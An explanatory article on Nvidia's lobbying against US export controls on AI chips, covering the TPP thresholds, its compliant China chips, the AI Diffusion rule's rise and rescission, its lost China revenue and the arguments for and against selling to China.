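# Nvidia's lobbying against AI chip export controls and hardware governance

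## How US controls on AI chips work and what they cost Nvidia

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most capable AI chips to China. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or to some buyers, without a government licence. Nvidia, a Californian company that began with graphics cards for video games, designs most of these AI chips. They carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training an AI model (setting its internal numbers by passing data through it) and running the finished model for users.

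Nvidia responded to the early rounds of controls by designing slower chips that complied with them. From January 2025 it opposed the controls more openly, attacking that month's AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Nvidia has also rejected proposals to build enforcement into the chips themselves. Its opponents in Congress and research institutes want tighter controls. The Trump administration has allowed some sales to China, but not of Nvidia's newest chips.

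### Licences and how officials review them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members often attach other measures. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act lets the agency keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports of them and require licences. It also lets BIS issue a final rule without a draft or comment period, so Nvidia's terms of sale can change quickly. The 2026 rule took effect the day it was published.

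A licence is permission for a specific export to a specific buyer. The exporter applies, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers start from refusal, and the law firm Fenwick describes refusal as almost certain. Under case-by-case review, there is no default answer, and officials weigh each application on its evidence. The exporter still needs a licence and may not get one. The standard also affects how many applications BIS receives. When it moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

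The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China to a wide group of other countries, many of which the agency thought might serve as transit points. It set a presumption of approval for most of those countries, but a presumption of denial for any buyer there whose parent company was headquartered in China. BIS made this exception because it had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad.

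### Total processing performance

To say which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula in the 2023 rule is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one particular step: multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts that step as two operations, hence the 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. In practice one can take the speed on a chip's data sheet, which already includes the factor of two, and multiply it by the number of bits.

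TPP accounts for bit length so that a chip doesn't rate higher or lower merely because its maker quotes its speed at a different bit length. Many AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and both speeds give the same TPP. The main threshold is 4,800, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that data sheets often advertise, which chips reach only when many of the numbers are zero.

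Nvidia's H100, from 2022, belongs to the generation of chips the company calls Hopper. The H200 is a later Hopper chip with more and faster memory. The H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to stay below the US limits on sales to China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP as a multiple of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
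| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 0.49 | 4.0 |

The H20's TPP is about 15% of the H100's, and the H200's is no higher than the H100's. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is much more powerful, and its B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000. Nvidia began shipping the next generation, Rubin, in 2026.

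### Why memory bandwidth matters separately

TPP measures only how fast a chip calculates. The last column of the table shows how fast each chip can read numbers from its memory, which the H20 does faster than the H100. This matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each token.

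The H20 has 15% of the H100's calculating power, but it can generate text faster for a single user because it reads memory faster. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for each token. At 4.0 terabytes per second, an H20 can do this about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. An H100 manages about 48. Each token also takes roughly 140 billion operations, but even the H20 could do that calculation some 2,000 times a second, so its processors spend most of their time waiting for memory.

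The H20's advantage shrinks as it serves more users at once, because an operator can read the model once for all of them, and calculating power then becomes the limit. In this simplified example, which ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, the H20 reaches that limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Training always uses large batches of data, so the H20 is far behind the H100 there. TPP reflects the H20's weakness at training models but not its strength at running them.

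The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, but BIS added one in January 2026, when it opened the way to case-by-case review for H200-class chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, is just below the TPP limit at 20,800. The B200 doesn't meet either requirement.

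### Rule and redesign, 2022 to 2025

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). That rule covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on a forerunner of the total processing performance (TPP) measure and 600 gigabytes per second in data transfer with other chips. The rule considered transfer speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links hold back the whole cluster. The A100, then Nvidia's established data-centre chip, narrowly reached both limits, and the new H100 also reached them.

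The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so lowering one was enough to avoid them. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had the same 16-bit speed as the A100 and H100 but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy them without a licence for about a year.

BIS closed that route in October 2023, writing that it had learned that chips outside the first rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed limit and judged chips by their computing performance alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its China chips around the link-speed limit. The A800, with the A100's TPP of 4,992, was just over the new threshold, and the H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP. CSET notes that the new criteria also covered some gaming chips and slower data-centre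 chips.

BIS wanted to prevent further "technical workarounds", especially the purchase of many small chips that together equal a large one. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. BIS also created a lower tier for data-centre chips, which exporters could ship to China if they notified the agency first and it did not object within 25 days. This tier covered less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

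The H20 is below the remaining thresholds. Its TPP of about 2,370 is just under 2,400, and its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, under 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or a notice. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia also restored the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the H800's links.

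One can read this sequence as evasion or as ordinary compliance. Nvidia broke no rule by selling chips under a published limit, and designers can see from a numerical limit exactly what they may build. But each design also kept capabilities that the rule in force did not measure, and BIS twice had to tighten its controls to cover them. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, allowed sales again that summer, and approved the H200 for selected Chinese buyers from December.

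### From export licences to functions in the chip

An export licence applies when a chip leaves the country. After that, the government relies largely on records, customer checks and inspections to know where the chip is. A legally exported chip can still be moved to a country or user not allowed to have it, and concern about this practice, called diversion, has drawn attention to the hardware itself.

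Compute governance means controlling computing hardware to observe, limit or direct AI development. Its supporters argue that advanced chips are easier to control than software or data, because chips are physical objects made by very few producers, while anyone can copy software and data almost for free. Export controls are its most developed form so far.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that helps enforce or verify a rule about a chip's use. It can be in the chip, its firmware (the basic software stored on the device) or its supporting software. It could report a fact, such as the chip's location, or restrict what the chip does. The difference matters in the dispute with Nvidia because a mechanism that only reports gives an outsider much less power over the chip.

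Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. In ping-based verification, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A kill switch is a built-in feature that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. Nvidia rejects kill switches, backdoors, and any legal duty to track its chips.

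### Nvidia's revenue from China

The cost to Nvidia depends partly on what counts as a Chinese sale. Nvidia used to classify sales by billing address. On that basis, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists Chinese revenue of $5.79 billion in fiscal 2023, a little over a fifth of the company's total, and $17.11 billion in fiscal 2025. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025.) Nvidia now classifies sales by where the customer is headquartered. The table shows this newer series, from the company's annual report as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

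| Fiscal year | China, including Hong Kong ($ billion) | All revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

The change of method alone adds almost $8 billion to the fiscal 2025 figure. Both series cover every product, including gaming cards, and the newer one counts goods that Chinese customers had delivered outside China. Neither separates out the AI chips for data centres in China that the controls target.

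Nvidia's data-centre sales to China fell sharply. In November 2023 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that China and the other affected countries had been supplying 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue. One quarter later, China's share was in the middle single digits. Sales of the H20 chip restored some of that revenue, reaching $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, before a new licence requirement stopped shipments. The company then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and by late October it had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under licence, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025). Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) put data-centre chip sales to China in the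 quarter to October at essentially nil.

Permission to sell the H200 did not quickly change this. When Nvidia released its results for the quarter to January 2026, Kress said that Washington had approved small amounts but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet. She added that "we do not know whether any imports will be allowed into China", as quoted in Lilly's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*. In November 2026 Kress, by then also interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia would no longer ship its licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

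Despite the controls, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. If none of that data-centre revenue came from China, and China could have made up a fifth of a larger total, a crude calculation puts the lost sales at about $27 billion for the quarter.

That figure probably overstates what the controls cost Nvidia. It assumes that Nvidia could have had the extra chips made, but manufacturing capacity is so scarce that the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Nvidia may be able to sell the chips to American buyers instead. The figure also attributes all of the loss to the US controls, although by 2026 it was also unclear whether the Chinese government would let the chips in.

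## Nvidia's case against the controls and its fight over the AI Diffusion rule

Nvidia has a financial reason to want the Chinese market back, but it makes its public case in terms of American interests. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, argues that broad controls weaken the United States in its competition with China. He makes several independent claims, so Nvidia could be wrong about the Chinese military, for instance, and still be right about Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

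### Huawei's protected market

Huang made his best-known attack on the controls in May 2025 at Computex, a trade show in Taiwan. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% before the Biden administration's curbs to 50%. He added that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development", according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025).

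The argument starts from the cost of designing an advanced chip, which is high however few are sold, so a chipmaker needs a large market to pay for each generation. Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia still need chips, and Huang expects them to take the "second best", as DW reported. Their orders would then help pay for Huawei's next design, and their engineers would find the faults in its software. Once its products were good enough, Huawei could sell them abroad with a large home market behind it. On an earnings call that month, Huang told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

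In remarks prepared for two House committees in December 2026, Huang warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", as reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment while the United States had no comparable supplier. Washington then spent years persuading allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks without an American product to offer instead.

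Nvidia's falling market share in China is limited evidence that the controls failed. The Chinese government was already subsidising domestic chips before the controls began in 2022, and comparing market share at two dates can't separate the effect of those subsidies from the effect of the controls. Market share also doesn't measure whether the controls achieved their purpose. BIS set out to limit China's computing power, and China could end up with fewer or worse chips than it would otherwise have had even if Nvidia lost half the market. Huang counts the controls as a failure because American companies lost sales, but whether they failed to achieve BIS's aim depends on how fast Huawei can replace the chips Nvidia is barred from selling.

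In 2026 Beijing was also closing the Chinese market, though the argument assumes that only Washington was. Nvidia disclosed in its August quarterly filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling every H200 its American licences covered, EconoTimes reported, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its fiscal year. Looser American rules can't fully open the Chinese market if the Chinese government protects it for Huawei.

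### Developers and Nvidia's software

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that run only on Nvidia's processors. AI developers have spent well over a decade writing and tuning code for it. To switch to another maker's chips, they have to rewrite part of that code, test it again and often put up with slower results for a while.

Huang argues that using Nvidia's chips ties people to American technology, and that export controls break that tie. He told investors in May 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that the platform that wins there is in a position to lead globally. Researchers share code, so a company in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to use a Chinese laboratory's code has a reason to buy the chips it was written for, whether those are Nvidia's or Huawei's Ascend chips. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang*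 (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate in December 2026, is that America does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

What Washington gains from China's dependence is less clear. Dependence gives the United States leverage over Chinese AI only if it is willing to withhold chips, and Huang objects to most of the restrictions it imposes. He could answer that the United States benefits instead from developers around the world improving an American platform. But Chinese companies can train on Nvidia's chips while paying engineers to adapt their software to Huawei's, in case the United States tightens its rules again. In that case, sales to China would delay Huawei's rise without preventing it, and the value of the delay would depend on what China did with the chips.

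### Foreign revenue and research

Nvidia's finances in early 2025 supported the claim that foreign sales pay for American research. That January, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than at home and that 17% of its revenue came from China. In fiscal 2025, the company spent about $12.9 billion on research and development, and its revenue from customers headquartered in China was nearly twice that amount.

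Since then the claim has become much weaker for Nvidia itself. Its revenue in a single quarter is now about nine times its research budget for all of fiscal 2025, and it forecasts further growth without any data-centre computing revenue from China. Nvidia is therefore more likely to run short of engineers and manufacturing capacity than of money for research.

This argument may be stronger for the rest of the industry than for Nvidia, because smaller chip designers have no comparable boom in orders to make up for losing sales in a country. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected in January 2025 that wider controls would cede strategic markets to foreign competitors.

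### The Chinese military

Supporters of the controls worry that the Chinese armed forces will use American chips. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military doesn't need Nvidia's chips, because China already has plenty of computing capacity, and couldn't rely on them, because Washington might cut off the supply at any time. In January 2026 the company went further, saying that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, with millions to spare.

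A military plausibly needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry does, and generals plausibly prefer a supplier their adversary can't cut off. But the reliability argument applies only to future deliveries, because chips that have already arrived keep working, and Nvidia itself insists that its products contain no kill switch. An army can also benefit from chips it doesn't own by using a model that a private Chinese company trained on Nvidia hardware. In that case, the relevant measure is the whole country's computing power, and Nvidia's count of chips for military applications excludes the chips used to train such a model.

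This claim is in tension with the one about Huawei. If China can already make millions of surplus chips, Huawei has much of the scale that Huang says American sales would prevent it from gaining. Both claims can be true only if the domestic chips are good enough for weapons but not for the best commercial models.

Huang has also become less certain in his answers. He once said he was sure that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). When the House committees questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, he largely answered that he didn't recall or didn't know. Two days later Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript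 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren is a political opponent, and the change in Huang's answers is better evidence than her accusation. It suggests that his earlier assurances went beyond what he knew.

### What Nvidia accepts

Huang doesn't call for an end to export controls. He told the House committees that "national security must set the boundaries" and that America is stronger when its companies compete within them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). At Nvidia's shareholder meeting in June 2026, he had said that the company would put national security ahead of sales (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*).

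Huang's Senate testimony contains the fullest list of concessions. He wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is "to comply fully", that export compliance is essential to national security, and that diversion of chips to China "will not be tolerated". He also wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which implies some ranking of customers by nationality. The disagreement is over how low a country must rank before Washington blocks sales to it, and which chips it should block.

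The testimony was also milder than the House statement of two days earlier, in which Huang had said that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. He didn't mention Huawei or 5G to the Senate. He described the disputes over China as "earnest policy debates" and admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He didn't withdraw any of his arguments, but he had good reason to sound conciliatory, because Congress had called him in over reports of smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers.

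### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

Nvidia's last major complaint is that broad controls offend friendly governments and push them towards other suppliers. The company made that complaint most forcefully against the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier controls had applied to China and a group of other countries. The new rule required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, but relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different buyers.

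BIS sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, among them Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying chips for use there without a licence. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost none. BIS capped imports by the remaining countries, which number about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Because the exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters, a Chinese firm couldn't qualify by opening a Japanese subsidiary.

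BIS set the caps in TPP, as it had the thresholds for China. A buyer in the middle group had several ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips | In B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 750 |
| Country cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 22,000 |
| Trusted national operator, per company | about 5.1 billion | about 320,000 | about 140,000 |

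Small orders needed no licence and didn't count towards the country's cap. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would approve by default until the country reached its cap and refuse after that. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. BIS set the limits by processing performance, so a country could buy far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips than of its older ones.

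Trusted-operator status, which BIS calls "validated end user", let a company skip individual licences for its data centres if it met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. A company from the middle group could apply for national status, with the limit shown in the table. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status and build almost anywhere. It could keep no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it had computing power equal to a million H100s, it could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the whole Malaysian cap for ordinary buyers.

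BIS also put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so a limit on chips achieves less if the weights leak. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models with openly published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

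The training threshold helps explain the size of the caps. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,700 of them would take nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations, and 50,000 would take about two months. A small buyer could therefore run models or train modest ones, but couldn't train one at the threshold in a useful time. A country could do so by putting its entire cap into one data centre, but it would then have no chips left for other uses.

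### Nvidia's objections

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" and protect against AI's security risks without stifling innovation, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The main worry was that China would get chips through other countries. Officials were also using the chips as a bargaining tool, because governments and companies that accepted American security standards could buy more of them.

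Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before its release. On the day it came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it "a 200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" in a statement on the company's website. BIS indeed published no draft, and took comments only after the rule had legally taken effect. But Nvidia and others had known enough about the rule to lobby against it. Exporters also didn't have to comply until 15 May 2025, the deadline for comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The law lets BIS skip the draft, and the Trump administration also published none when it eased the H200 policy a year later.

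Finkle also wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This was partly right, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, just over the 4,800 threshold. But most gaming cards fall well below the threshold, and BIS had a separate licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The country caps were aimed at data-centre chips such as the H100, which is about three times as fast as the RTX 4090 and costs many times as much. Finkle also called these chips "mainstream", which is accurate only in the sense that every large AI company uses them.

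His charge that Washington would control how American chips and software "are designed and marketed globally" is half right. Officials would have decided how much computing power Nvidia could sell in most of the world's countries. But BIS didn't tell Nvidia how to design anything, although Nvidia's slowed-down chips for China show how strongly a threshold can influence a design.

The limits favoured large cloud companies from America and its allies over local ones, which also supports the complaint that the administration was trying to "rig market outcomes". A Malaysian data-centre company would have had to share the country's cap or apply for national status, while a trusted American rival could build in Malaysia under its own allowance. Biden officials could defend this on security grounds, since they could supervise a few large American operators more easily than hundreds of foreign ones.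 Microsoft and Oracle evidently thought the limits on their own expansion outweighed the advantage.

Finkle's boldest claim, that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", is hard to accept. BIS had reported in 2023 that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. At the December 2026 hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's transcript. All three countries were in the capped group, so the rule would have limited how many chips were available to rent there, though the cap alone wouldn't have stopped Chinese customers from renting them.

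The rule did have a large gap. If about thirty buyers had each ordered the most that the rule allowed in a year without a licence, together they could have imported as much as a country's entire three-year cap. A smuggler with enough front companies could have done the same. Finkle would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the rule burdened honest buyers more than determined smugglers.

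The strongest objection was that the rule capped friendly countries. Fortune (2025) noted that the caps extended to close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were exempt, so the rule split a single market in which goods otherwise move freely. Most capped countries planned to buy far fewer than the 50,000 H100s they were allowed over three years, but a cap gives a government a reason to look for another supplier even if it never reaches the limit. Officials answered that a country could get more chips through an agreement, which meant that an ally like Poland would have to negotiate for what France already had.

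Nvidia later gave a different reason for rejecting the rule. In a 2025 statement against a bill that would have given American chip buyers priority, the company called the rule self-defeating and based on "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is a derisive name for someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In a January 2026 podcast, Huang complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". In September 2026, he said AI should advance "as fast as we can" despite warnings from other industry leaders, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026).

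The label doesn't describe the rule accurately. BIS justified the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and people can want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, an aim Nvidia itself accepts, without believing that AI will end the world. Some supporters of chip controls do fear a catastrophe, however, and a threshold based on training operations reflects their view that more computing power makes more dangerous models.

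### Rescission and what followed

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, said it would publish a formal notice of rescission, and promised a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The agency's reasons were close to Nvidia's. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

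A week later, at Computex, Huang praised the decision. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported him saying that the rule's basic assumptions had proved "fundamentally flawed" and that the United States had to "maximize and accelerate our diffusion, not limit it" to stay ahead. Some coverage, such as BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), also took his "failure" remark as aimed at the diffusion rule, but no exporter ever had to obey that rule, so it can't have caused the losses he described. His market share figures are evidence about the older controls on China, which the administration had just tightened by requiring a licence for the H20.

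Fortune (2025) described BIS's revocation of the AI Diffusion rule in May 2025 as part of a series of measures. On the same day, the agency also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, cautioned them about letting American chips train Chinese AI models, and published advice on spotting diversion. The Ascend warning addressed Nvidia's worry about Huawei by discouraging foreign buyers from choosing Huawei's chips, a method Nvidia had not emphasised.

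Without the diffusion rule, the 2023 licence requirements still applied, but model weights were no longer specifically controlled. The administration negotiated the largest foreign projects country by country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

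Even if a GB300 is counted as no faster than the older B200, each authorisation comes to about 1.26 billion TPP. Under the Biden rule, ordinary buyers in each country would have shared 790 million TPP over three years. G42 and Humain might still have obtained that many chips as trusted national operators, which also had to meet security conditions. But the Biden administration published its limits for every country in advance, while the Trump administration settled the amounts in separate negotiations.

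## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of strict controls judge a chip sale by the computing power it adds to China. Matt Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, made their case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS opened the way to H200 sales. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank. He compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. Jon Finer, who held a similar post under Biden, said at the same hearing that he could think of no good reason to let China fill its gap in computing power, MeriTalk reported.

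Pottinger's submarine comparison assumes part of what he had to show, because that kind of propulsion has only a military use, while companies mostly buy H200s for commercial work. The underlying argument is that computing power limits the AI a country can build and run, and that China can't make enough good chips, so each American chip sold there eases the limit. Its last step is that some of the gain reaches the armed forces and intelligence services, because Chinese companies must cooperate with them.

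### Computing power and China's shortage of chips

Pottinger granted that China has brilliant engineers, plenty of data and heavily subsidised power plants, but he called its lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States.

Developers use chips for experiments as well as for training and running models. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Claude developer Anthropic, argues that researchers need chips to find more efficient methods, because they find them by running experiments. The argument is a reply to people who expect Chinese engineers to make up for missing chips with such methods. A lab with more chips can also get more out of each improvement.

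Chinese AI leaders describe the same shortage. Days before Pottinger testified, Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most, because of the gap in computing power. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that commentators who want China to buy H200s also call computing power the greatest barrier to its AI development. People who want more chips have an interest in stressing the shortage, but Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly gone abroad to train their main models, using American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

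Chinese models are not far behind, which complicates this step of the argument. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was at least several months. It attributes China's progress partly to smuggled and rented chips, and partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up.

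China struggles to make chips largely because it can't buy the machines it needs. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon using very short-wavelength light, and only one company, a Dutch one, sells the machines. Chinese manufacturers have to use older tools in a highly inefficient process, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. They also have trouble making enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Finer put China's output at 1% to 3% of the computing power that Western democracies can produce.

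Supporters expect the gap between American and Chinese chips to grow. Chris McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Pottinger quoted McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Pottinger also took Beijing's spending as a sign of desperation, citing nearly $70 billion set aside for the chip industry in December 2025. But a government might also spend that much because it expects to succeed, so the sum is weak evidence of how far behind China is.

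### What a sale adds

Huang argues that American chips take business from Huawei. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that they won't in the near future, because Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H200 adds to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

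The think tank estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and how much American companies use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. Unlimited sales are an extreme case, since BIS capped shipments when it eased the rule.

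Pottinger also denied that sales would make China dependent on American technology. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that even with Nvidia chips, China's "determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". On this view, Beijing would use the imports to catch up and then drop Nvidia.

None of this fully answers Huang's argument, which is also about later years. Huawei could sell everything it makes today and still gain from a protected market in 2030, when it might have more factories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely conceded the long-term point in an early 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast, saying China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he said the balance of power in AI would be at stake between 2026 and 2030. Someone who expects slower progress in AI should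 give Huang's argument more weight than Amodei does.

### From civilian companies to the armed forces

BIS requires exporters to certify that military users won't get access to the H200s they ship. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. It points out that a military customer can use a chip through the cloud without possessing it. The exporter has to rely on a company such as Alibaba to screen and report those customers, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services.

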